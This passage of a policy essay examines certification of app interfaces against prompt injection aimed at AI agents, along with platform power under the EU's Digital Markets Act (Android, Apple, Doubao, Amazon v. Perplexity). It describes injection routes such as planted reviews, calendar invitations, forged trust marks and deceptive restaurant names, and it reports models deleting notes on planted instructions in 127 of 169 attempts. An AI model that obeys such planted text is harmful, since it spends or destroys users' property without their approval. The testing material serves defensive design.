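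Developers' written descriptions are unreliable too. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI-based checker on 19,200 tools and found that 9.93% had descriptions that didn't match their code. One tool's description said it would get the user's approval before placing an order on an exchange, but its code placed the order immediately. *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,240 servers and found substantial mismatches in about 13%, including a service described as read-only that could change users' information.

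These results support a standard that includes a test. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that businesses could require certified labels before they connect a tool. The standards body would then write the requirements, and someone else would check whether tools meet them.

### When a certificate attracts the wrong applicants

In the 2000s, the company TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with the seal to about half a million other popular sites. It used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software signed up to websites and installed their downloads to detect spam and unwanted programs.

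Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. The difference remained after Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type.

Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, which occurs when an offer mostly attracts the people it suits least. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a site that plans to send spam gains a lot. If both can easily pass, the second has more reason to apply. A certificate is good news about a site only if:

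P(certified | trustworthy) > P(certified | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, TRUSTe had certified 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so the seal was bad news.

TRUSTe had little reason to be strict, because the sites it certified paid it up to $7,999 a year. It relied mainly on the sites' own assessments and reported only two revocations in ten years. None of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require any change.

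TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every site had to make changes before getting the seal. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's figures, because the seal covered privacy practices, and a site could follow TRUSTe's rules and still send hundreds of emails a week. Edelman, who served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct.

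BBBOnLine, a rival with stricter checks, did better. Three of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, though with so few sites the difference from uncertified sites may be due to chance. BBBOnLine had issued just 631 privacy seals and later closed the programme to new applicants.

The App Defense Alliance shares TRUSTe's basic weakness, since developers choose and pay the laboratories that assess their apps. Its published requirements, random scans and separate certification body are sensible precautions. A certifier of interfaces would need them too, along with a test that a bad interface is likely to fail.

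### A test for an interface

Nobody seems to have published a conformance test for provenance marks, effect labels and trusted action zones, but the experiments with planted text suggest how one could work. In the delivery app that lists Saffron House, the developer would give the tester a list of every field that outsiders can fill in, along with accounts for a customer, a restaurant and an advertiser.

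The tester types a different code word into each field, such as "kestrel-4471" in a review and "plover-2093" in a dish name. The code words contain no instructions, so they can't mislead a real user's agent. Software then opens every screen it can reach and searches the accessibility tree for the code words. The app fails if any of them isn't marked as third-party text.

Because each code word belongs to one field, the tester can also trace where that field's text is copied. The dish name might reappear in the basket, the receipt, a notification and the order history, but the developer may have marked it only on the menu. Tracing the copies would catch text that loses its mark when it is copied, as in Apple's timer example.

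Agents that work from screenshots need the marks to line up with the screenshot. Text-recognition software can find each code word in a screenshot and check that the marked area covers the whole word, including when the user has chosen a larger font or scrolled halfway down a list. The tester should also upload a picture that contains a code word, because attackers can put text in product photos.

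Next, the tester tries to forge a mark. The tester might post a review containing the characters that the agent's software uses to label trusted text, or place an advertisement designed to rewrite its own label, like the one in the experiment by Foerster and colleagues. To check the effect labels, the tester presses every control marked "harmless" or "reversible" and compares the account before and after. Either label would be false on an "Order again" button that charges the test card.

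The trusted action zone needs harsher tests. The tester has a second app on the phone draw an exact copy of the confirmation panel, and the agent's software must not receive a signal that a genuine zone is open. The tester also renames the restaurant "Free trial, press confirm" and checks that the panel shows the name as text from a third party. The tester then uses the restaurant's account to raise the price after the user has approved it, which should cancel the approval.

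In the final test, an agent tries to press "Confirm" itself, which should have no effect. Yao and colleagues tested a tool that deleted a note only if the call included a confirmation value, which the model could supply. When planted text asked for a deletion without mentioning that value, models supplied it anyway and deleted the note in 127 of 169 attempts.

The tester must repeat all this when the app changes. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) found that the entries for 11.9% of servers in the Model Context Protocol's registry changed within 30 days. Bharti also tried rechecking only the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past. This caught about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, and it could not catch newly added servers. Bharti recommends a recheck whenever a description changes, plus regular sweeps of the whole registry. A platform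 could likewise run the interface test on every app update and at random times in between.

A pass would show only that the marks were correct on the screens the tester reached that day. The tester could miss a screen that appears only in unusual cases, such as a disputed refund. The tester also wouldn't catch a developer who marks paid reviews as the app's own text. The agent's maker would have to test separately whether the agent follows the marks.

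The platform is the natural choice to run the code-word tests, since most of the testing can be automated and the platform already rechecks apps. An outside laboratory should test the trusted action zone, because the platform would be judging its own work. The zone would also need only one thorough test per version of the operating system, not one for every app.

### How large would the penalty have to be?

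A test deters cheating only if cheats expect to lose by it. Suppose a developer gains G a year by marking paid reviews as the app's own text. Each year an auditor examines a share a of all apps, and each audit finds a share d of the false labels. The auditor's chance of catching this developer in a year is p = a × d. A penalty F deters a developer who cares only about money if:

p × F > G, or F > G / (a × d)

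If the auditor examines 1% of apps each year and finds 80% of the false labels among them, the chance p of catching a given false label is 0.8%, and the penalty must exceed 125 times the gain. For a false label worth $10,000 a year, that is $1.25 million. Even over five years, the chance of catching the developer is only about 4%.

Few small developers could pay such a fine. A platform's heaviest penalty is usually expulsion, so developers risk losing only the value of their place in its store. That may deter an established delivery company, but not someone with a disposable account.

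Raising the chance of detection is more practical. If an automated test covered every app each year and found only half of the false labels, the penalty would need to be just over twice the gain. Auditors can also concentrate on likely offenders. Shi and colleagues found that 8.27% of servers accounted for 60.30% of the misdescribed tools. If an auditor could identify a group like that in advance and use the whole 1% budget on it, the necessary penalty for its members would fall from 125 times the gain to about ten times.

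That is optimistic, because Shi and colleagues identified the group only after checking every server. Bharti's result suggests that past behaviour does not reliably predict where the next problem will appear. Auditors should therefore still choose some apps at random, because developers with a clean record could otherwise cheat with little risk of being caught.

Automated tests also produce false alarms about honest developers. Afsar cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which manual checks confirmed fewer than half of the sampled alerts from security scanners. A person should confirm the fault before a platform imposes any serious penalty. For a first mistake, the Alliance's 90 days to fix the problem is about right. Expulsion makes more sense when there is evidence of intent, such as an app that shows correct marks only to accounts it identifies as belonging to testers.

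### Which apps should have to pass?

The Alliance's prices give a rough idea of what different rules would cost, though an interface test might cost more or less than a security test. The table assumes a store with 2.2 million apps, of which 5% handle payments or other high-risk functions, and testers who work 2,000 hours a year.

| Rule | Apps tested | Yearly cost to developers | Full-time testers |
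|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test for every app | 2.2 million | $6.6 billion to $13.2 billion | 35,200 |
| Scan and questionnaire for every app | 2.2 million | $1.1 billion | 8,800 |
| Laboratory test for high-risk apps only | 110,000 | $330 million to $660 million | 1,760 |

Full laboratory testing of every app isn't feasible, because only eight laboratories now do this work for the Alliance. Requiring it only for high-risk apps is more realistic, and Google (2022) described a similar approach for the Alliance's assessment of cloud apps. Low-risk apps can use a self-assessment or an automated scan, while a laboratory may assess apps that have many users, handle very sensitive data or have had a recent security breach.

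Limiting the whole scheme to payment apps would leave a gap, however, because an attacker can put the instruction in a calendar invitation and have the agent spend the money in another app. Provenance marks therefore matter wherever strangers' text appears, while the strictest tests of effect labels and confirmation can focus on apps where an action could do serious harm.

A voluntary label would be the easiest to introduce, but the Alliance's 45 apps suggest that few developers would apply. Developers would have more reason to apply if agents trusted certified apps' own text and distrusted everything else. But that would also make the label more attractive to developers who want to misuse it, so it would need a test at least as strict as a compulsory label's.

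For a small developer, $3,000 to $6,000 a year could be more than the app earns. The Linux Foundation notes that developers often pay for separate certification on each platform, which multiplies the cost. Platforms could avoid this by accepting one another's certificates. They could also run the code-word test for free and exempt screens built entirely from standard components they have already tested.

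Exemptions should depend on what an app does, not on the size of the company that makes it. A calculator that displays no outside content and takes no consequential actions doesn't need testing. Exempting small companies would be a mistake, because a stranger's text is just as dangerous in a small company's app as in a large one's.

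## Who would gain power from a certification rule?

Whoever writes the test for interfaces also influences which apps and agents people can use. In a similar case on 16 July 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the European Union's competition rules, ordered Google to open Android to rival AI assistants, but let Google require them to pass a safety certification before using the most sensitive features.

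The order applies the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that puts special duties on gatekeepers, the very large platforms through which other businesses reach their customers. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper must let other companies use, free of charge, the same operating system features that its own services use.

### What Google kept for Gemini

About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device, according to *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the European Commission's summary of the decision. On those devices, Google reserved many of the features that make an assistant useful almost entirely for Gemini. Gemini could respond to a spoken wake word, detect what the user was doing and act in other apps, while assistants users installed could not.

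Computer Control is the clearest example of this power. Google limits it to preinstalled assistants by requiring a permission that ordinary apps can't get. A phone maker could preinstall a rival assistant, so Google isn't the only company that can give one access. But users who prefer another company's agent can't grant it the permission themselves.

Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, argues that this could give Google control of the market for assistants. Most people carry one phone, so a rival that works badly on that phone has no other way to reach them. Google used to pay phone makers and browsers to make its search engine the default, which deprived rivals of the searches they needed to improve. Scott Morton expects the same pattern with assistants, since they also improve through use.

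The comparison has limits. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), writing on Google's behalf in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, point out that tens of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android every day. Those rivals have plenty of users but lack the ability to act in other apps, which matters more as people hand over whole tasks.

### Eleven features, or twelve, or thirteen

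The Commission's summary lists 11 features that Google must open. For five of them, Google may require certification.

| Purpose | Features | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | Long press on the home button; wake words | No |
| Understanding the situation | Data that apps store on the phone; context-aware suggestions; live input from the microphone, camera and screen | Yes, except for live input |
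| Taking action | Structured actions; screen operation; system settings | Yes |
| Using the phone's resources | Models already on the phone; the rival's own models; running in the background | No |

Other accounts give different totals. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, counts 13 features in the April draft and 12 in the final decision. It treats proactive suggestions as dropped and access to Google's own apps as a separate feature. The Commission's summary includes both, but places suggestions under context-aware intelligence and access to apps such as Gmail under structured actions. The totals therefore seem to differ mostly because the features are grouped differently.

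Google must open the features to rivals in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. Rivals' access must work as well as Google's own, including on other manufacturers' phones, and must not involve needless steps. When Google adds a function to one of these features for Gemini, rivals must get it at the same time.

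The decision is binding, although this type of proceeding cannot lead to fines, as the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains. On 28 September, Google asked the EU's General Court to annul all or part of the decision, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Such a lawsuit does not suspend a Commission decision unless the court orders a suspension.

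### Google as examiner

Google must publish draft certification terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May. It must start accepting applications the day it publishes the final terms, and answer each one within four weeks. An assistant that failed its first assessment would have about two months to improve before the August deadline.

The conditions must be objective and non-discriminatory, and may cover only privacy, security and integrity, so Google can't, for example, demand a share of a rival's revenue. Independent certifiers, as well as Google, will be able to assess assistants.

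According to Wolters Kluwer, Google approves the certifiers, can revoke any certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if Google has a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause immediate harm. The decision sets no clear standard for that evidence. Google could therefore cut off a rival's access on its own, and the rival would have to appeal to a body that Google chose.

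Some of the criteria give Google wide discretion. An assistant needs "advanced reasoning capabilities" and must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Neither phrase gives a number an outsider could check. Wolters Kluwer contrasts this with a technical interface, which anyone can call to see whether it works as documented. The decision also dropped several requirements to build or open such interfaces, and reduced the number of progress reports Google must supply for publication. Rivals will find it harder to show that Google treats them worse than it treats Gemini.

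The Commission was stricter in its earlier decision on connecting other companies' devices to iPhones. It said a gatekeeper could not choose which companies benefited, and that trust was too subjective to justify a restriction. Wolters Kluwer suspects that the Commission changed its approach because it considers AI agents riskier than accessories.

That would be a defensible reason, because an AI agent could read a stranger's message and then empty a bank account, which a headset can't do. But the greater risk justifies making the tests stricter rather than vaguer. The Commission could have kept the tests and given the final say to someone other than Google.

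### What Google wanted instead

Google objects that the decision gives it too little control. In *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, a statement published the same day, the company argued that phone makers already vet assistants before granting them powerful permissions, and that the decision removes this protection. Kleidermacher and Liderman, who work on Android security at Google, set out three specific complaints.

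Google objects first to the exemption for live input. Any app could ask for continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen without certification, which malware authors would value. The Commission answers that users must consent under the same conditions as for Google's services. Consent is weak protection against a scammer who talks the user through the consent screen, so Google has the better argument here.

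They also say that users must be able to bypass certification and let any app operate the screen. Scammers could exploit this too. But the bypass limits Google's power, because an assistant that Google unfairly rejected could still reach users who wanted it. Without the bypass, the quality of the appeals process would matter much more. One compromise would be to make users wait a day before the bypass took effect, since a scam call depends on keeping the victim under pressure.

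Google's third complaint is that outside certifiers could approve assistants "without any oversight" by Google or phone makers. But on Wolters Kluwer's reading of the decision, Google can approve the certifier and revoke the certificate. Those powers would give it considerable oversight, even though it may have no say over an individual approval.

Twelve outside security experts signed Google's post. Several work for companies that test or certify products, including the head of TrustCB, the certification body that the App Defense Alliance uses. Their expertise is relevant, but their employers could earn money from stricter testing requirements.

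Apple supported Google, telling the Commission that the April draft would create unjustifiable privacy and security risks (Apple, 2026). *Apple Defends Google Against EU Proposal to Give AI Rivals Access* (MacRumors, 2026) reports that Apple wrote in the same submission that the draft's only discernible goal was "open and unfettered access". Apple has an interest in the outcome because Article 6(7) also applies to iPhones. *Google and Apple’s Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-in on Security and Privacy* (Colville, 2026) treats the security argument as a lobbying strategy. *Consumers need not fear Google’s DMA privacy claims, EU’s Ribera says* (Hirst, 2026) reports that Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, also rejected Google's warnings.

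A company can have a selfish motive and still be right about a danger. Prompt injection is real, as Google acknowledges on its help page for Gemini. Google's incentives matter more when a rule lets Google decide how much danger is acceptable and which companies can be trusted.

### From certified assistants to certified interfaces

The Android programme certifies assistants, not interfaces. It tests whether an assistant is hard enough to mislead, and it would not require the delivery app in the earlier example to mark its customer reviews.

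Certifying interfaces would probably leave examiners less discretion than certifying assistants. Two testers who run the code-word test described earlier should get the same result, but they would be unlikely to agree on whether an assistant is "adequately hardened".

The duty of equal access would matter just as much. If Android passed provenance marks to Gemini but not to other agents, developers would do the work of marking their apps, but only Google's assistant would become safer. Google could then cite its rivals' worse safety records as a reason to keep them out. In Europe, the DMA would probably forbid Google from withholding the marks, because they would be an operating system feature that its own service used. Elsewhere, a certification rule would need to require equal access explicitly.

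If developers had to pass an interface test to stay in an app store, Article 6(12) of the DMA would also apply. It requires designated app stores to offer business users fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions of access, and to publish those conditions along with a way to settle disputes. Developers would therefore have a legal basis for challenging an unfair test, even though the July decision does not cover them.

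### Apple decides what an app may become

Apple controls both the iPhone's operating system and its main app store, so it can shape the market for agents even without a certification programme. In March 2026, it began blocking updates to popular "vibe coding" apps, in which people describe an app or website in ordinary language and an AI agent builds it. MacRumors reports that these apps broke a rule against running code that changes what the app itself or other apps can do.

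The rule has a sound purpose, since an app that can rewrite itself may become something Apple's reviewers would have rejected. But it also protects Apple's business, because people who can make their own small apps inside someone else's have less reason to buy apps from the App Store. An outsider can't tell from the blocked updates which concern weighed more.

Reports emerged in May that Apple planned to admit agent apps. By then, it was also asking developers to connect their apps to Siri. Some hesitated because they feared Apple would use the connection to collect commissions. Apple told some of them that it would not charge at first but might later. A developer who labels an app's actions for Apple could end up paying Apple for the orders that Siri places.

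Apple has discussed letting developers bundle an agent with an app, so that users download both together, according to an early December report, *Apple Is Considering an App Store for iPhone AI Agents* (Quintet, 2026). Apple has not announced a store for agents. The report, which relays the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman, estimates that Apple earns more than $20 billion a year from the App Store and roughly as much from its search deal with Google. Both sources of revenue depend on people opening apps and searching the web themselves. Bundling agents with apps would keep the distribution of agents inside Apple's store.

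Apple's own agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks, may not arrive until late 2027 or later. If Apple sets the rules for outside agents before then, it will be writing them for a market it plans to enter.

### Why Siri AI is missing from European iPhones

In June 2026, Apple said it would not release Siri AI, the new version of its assistant, on iPhones and iPads in the EU that autumn. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) blames regulators for rejecting every proposal the company made for supporting other assistants safely. Stan's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026) reports that these included a "Trusted System Agent" and an 18-month rollout plan.

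Both Apple and the Commission claimed to be protecting users. The Commission's spokesperson, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, blamed Apple, replying that the company had been unable to develop a way to open the system that met the EU's own privacy and security standards.

Apple did offer Siri AI to Europeans on Mac computers and the Vision Pro headset. The DMA's duty to share features covers the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not those of the Mac or Vision Pro. Apple was therefore willing to give Europeans the assistant where it did not have to give rivals the same access. This is equally consistent with Apple's claim that opening the system is the risky part and with the view that Apple wanted to keep an advantage.

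By October, Gurman saw the delay as an attempt to pressure the Commission and expected it to last at least five more months, according to van Genabith's *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (2026). Siri AI was still unavailable in the EU in early November, although mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) described the outlook as optimistic. It also called Apple's explanation a pretext, because the company could have launched the assistant without some of its features.

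The dispute shows that a certification rule would not remove a platform's power to withhold a safety feature when it dislikes the conditions attached. Users will miss the feature before they understand why it was withheld. A regulator that required platforms to share provenance marks would have to expect the same threat.

### A privacy prompt that favoured its owner

Apple's App Tracking Transparency, a protective rule that competitors attacked as self-serving, is the closest precedent. Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission through a standard prompt before they track users across other companies' apps and websites. Many people refuse, which makes targeted advertising less profitable for the apps. Apple sells advertising too, but its own apps did not have to show the prompt. Apple defined tracking as combining data from different companies, which excluded its use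 of data from its own services.

Three national competition authorities objected to how the rule worked, though not to its aim of protecting privacy. In March 2025, the French authority fined Apple €150 million, saying the rule's design was neither necessary for that aim nor proportionate to it. Apple's prompt didn't meet all the requirements of European privacy law, so apps had to show a second one. Users therefore had to agree to tracking twice but only had to refuse it once. Apple's own apps at first didn't ask for consent to personalised advertising, and later asked once.

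The Italian authority reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 and fined Apple €98.6 million. It found that Apple had imposed the rule on developers unilaterally and could have protected users just as well by letting developers ask for consent in a single step.

In a preliminary assessment published in February 2025, the German authority criticised Apple's definition of tracking, which left out Apple's own use of data. It also found that users of other companies' apps could face up to four consent prompts in a row, while users of Apple's apps saw at most two, and that the wording of Apple's own prompts encouraged them to agree.

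Small differences of this kind add up. If one user in ten refused or gave up at each prompt, 81% would get through two prompts and 66% through four.

Apple warned in October 2025 that it might have to withdraw the feature in Europe. That December, the German authority began consulting publishers and advertisers on changes Apple had offered. Apple would make its own prompts and those for other companies' apps neutral and largely alike in wording and design, and would help developers get valid consent in fewer steps. These changes would keep the protection and remove most of the advantage, which suggests that the protection never required the advantage.

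A certification rule for agents could repeat each of these faults. A platform could define "third-party content" so that its own advertisements counted as system content. It could ask users to confirm a purchase once when its own assistant makes it and twice when a rival does. It could also duplicate existing legal requirements, so that developers have to show compliance twice.

### When the app shuts the agent out

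App owners can use safety as a reason to exclude agents too. In December 2025, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released its Doubao assistant on a phone made by ZTE. The assistant had deep access to the operating system and could operate other companies' apps by reading the screen and tapping. Within days, users reported that WeChat was logging them out when the assistant used it. WeChat's owner, Tencent, said it had taken no special action and that the assistant might have triggered its existing security checks. Alibaba's shopping and payment apps and several banks' apps also restricted the assistant.

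ByteDance switched off the assistant's control of WeChat. It then limited the assistant's use in banking and payment apps, in some games, and for collecting rewards that apps offer their users. The reasons differ. A bank is liable for fraud and can't easily tell a helpful agent from malware that taps the same buttons. A game or rewards scheme loses its purpose if software takes part in place of people.

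The exclusion of shopping agents is harder to explain by safety alone. In January 2026, Alibaba began letting its own assistant, Qwen, order from its shopping and travel services. Qwen uses connections that Alibaba built for it, which are probably safer than reading the screen. But Alibaba could offer ByteDance the same connections, and whether to do so is a business decision.

Some voluntary Chinese industry standards have favoured "dual authorisation", under which an agent needs permission from both the user and the app before it acts. This protects users better than their consent alone, because the app's developer knows which actions are dangerous. It also gives every large app a veto over outside agents.

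### Amazon v. Perplexity

An American court has considered the same question. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an agent that can shop on Amazon from the user's account. Amazon said the agent posed as an ordinary Chrome browser, got around a technical block and put customers' data at risk. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a user should have the same rights as the user, and that Amazon mainly wanted people to keep seeing its advertisements.

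In March 2026, a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. The judge found strong evidence that Comet had entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. On that view, the user's consent isn't enough under American computer-access law. An appeals court paused the order later that month. Neither ruling settled the legal question, but the pause let Comet continue for the time being.

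An agent should identify itself so that a shop knows when software is operating an account and can investigate mistakes and ask for extra confirmation. But Amazon runs its own shopping assistants, including one that buys from other retailers' websites. If it could exclude all outside agents on safety grounds without proving a specific danger, it could keep its customers from comparing its prices with anyone else's.

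### How marks could help an app owner

Provenance marks could give app owners a new way to exclude agents. If agents distrust unmarked content, an owner can keep them out by omitting the marks, without blocking them or going to court. The agents then fail or keep asking the user for help, and the owner can say the app isn't certified for them.

A marketplace that sells its own goods alongside other sellers' could also benefit from marking its pages correctly. Its own product descriptions would carry the "app" mark and the other sellers' would carry the "third-party" mark, so an agent that finds "app" text more credible would favour the marketplace's products. Agent makers can prevent this by using the mark only to decide whether the agent may follow instructions in a text. The agent should be equally sceptical of a claim that a kettle boils in two minutes whether the marketplace or another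 seller wrote it.

The marks would also cost app owners money. An agent that can reliably recognise advertisements can also skip them, so a shop or delivery service that earns money from paid listings has a reason to mark those listings as its own content. A tester with an advertiser's account could catch this, as described earlier. A fair scheme should account for the temptation, because the apps that would lose income from honest labelling are the ones where agents are most likely to spend money.

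### Should one platform set the rules?

The case for a central rule is strongest for the format of the marks. If Amazon, Tencent and thousands of small developers each invented their own format, agents would have to learn all of them, and attackers would look for the ones that agents misread. A platform reaches nearly every app on its phones, and it can publish one format and build it into the components that developers already use. The web's labels for user-generated links also had a published format, but no one required sites to use them, and few do.

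Unlike a standards body, a platform can also enforce a rule by rejecting an update or removing an app. Without that threat, the developers who gain from false marks would be the least likely to correct them.

The main argument against a central rule is that the platform competes with the companies it judges. It gains if rivals have to wait for approval, even if each decision looks reasonable. A central rule also spreads mistakes. If a platform's definition of third-party content leaves out advertisements, every agent on its phones will have the same gap. Competing standards might show that another definition works better.

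These arguments apply to different jobs. The format benefits from having a single author, which could be an open standards body with app developers, agent makers and security researchers as members. Enforcing the rule requires the platform's control of the store. Deciding whether a rival has passed requires neither a single author nor control of the store, and it is the job with the greatest conflict of interest. Giving all three jobs to Google or Apple would give them more power than certification requires.

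Leaving the matter to app owners would also give large companies power over agent makers. WeChat and Amazon can set terms for any agent, and without a common rule each would decide for itself what counts as safe. A small agent maker might prefer one examiner with published rules to a hundred app owners who publish none.

### Which safeguards would work?

Published criteria are the easiest safeguard to adopt, and the Android decision already requires them. They work only if an outsider can apply them and predict the result. "Adequately hardened" is too vague for that. A better criterion would specify the test, the number of attempts the attacker gets and the highest acceptable success rate. Publishing alone would not have fixed App Tracking Transparency, because the problem was Apple's definition of tracking, which was public from the start.

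Holding the platform's own assistant to the same rules as its rivals would have dealt with most of what the three authorities criticised. It could also mean that the platform's assistant fails. In the *MobileWorldSafety* tests described earlier, Google's Gemini 3 Pro would have failed a 50% limit on successful attacks, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have passed. Those are older models, tested without the safeguards of a finished assistant, so the results are weak evidence of which product is safer now. But they show why Google should have to meet any limit it sets for others.

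The Commission requires non-discriminatory conditions but doesn't say in its summary whether Gemini must be certified. Someone other than Google should certify it. A regulator could also check for equal treatment by giving Gemini and a rival the same hundred orders on the same phone. If the rival's users had to confirm twice as often, Google would have to explain why.

The same principle should apply to app owners. A bank that lets no agent make transfers is applying a safety rule, but a shop that lets only its own agent buy things should have to show what makes other agents more dangerous, and should admit those that meet the same conditions.

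Outside testing reduces the conflict of interest if the testers are independent. Under the Android decision, Google approves the certifiers, so a laboratory could worry about losing its approval if it passes too many of Google's rivals. A laboratory paid by the assistant's maker has an incentive to pass the assistant, as the record of TRUSTe's privacy seals showed. A public body could weaken both incentives by approving the laboratories and assigning each application to one at random.

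The criteria could also come from legislation. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a think-tank briefing that criticises the Commission's approach, proposes opening ordinary app-level access to everyone and making deep system access conditional on certification under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. Google could then no longer write the conditions to suit itself. But general security standards don't yet include tests for the main danger. Kleidermacher and Liderman note that a European standard for securing AI, published in December 2025, doesn't address the threats specific to agents. Until a standard does, someone has to write the detailed tests. Google's engineers know Android best, so they could draft the tests for a public body to approve.

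Reasons and appeals matter most when a platform acts quickly. If a certified agent starts emptying users' accounts, Google has to be able to suspend it within hours, before any appeals body could meet. But the suspension might then continue after the emergency has passed. It could therefore lapse after, say, 14 days unless an independent reviewer confirms it, so that a rival suspended by mistake would lose two weeks of business instead of a year. Google would have to tell the agent's maker straight away which behaviour caused the suspension, and give the reviewer the evidence.

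Interface certification needs the same protection for developers. The platform should tell a rejected developer which screen failed, which text carried the wrong mark and how the tester found the fault. If the developer can repeat the test and get a different result, the appeal is easy to decide. The platform shouldn't be able to remove an app for a fault it can't describe precisely enough for anyone to repeat the test.
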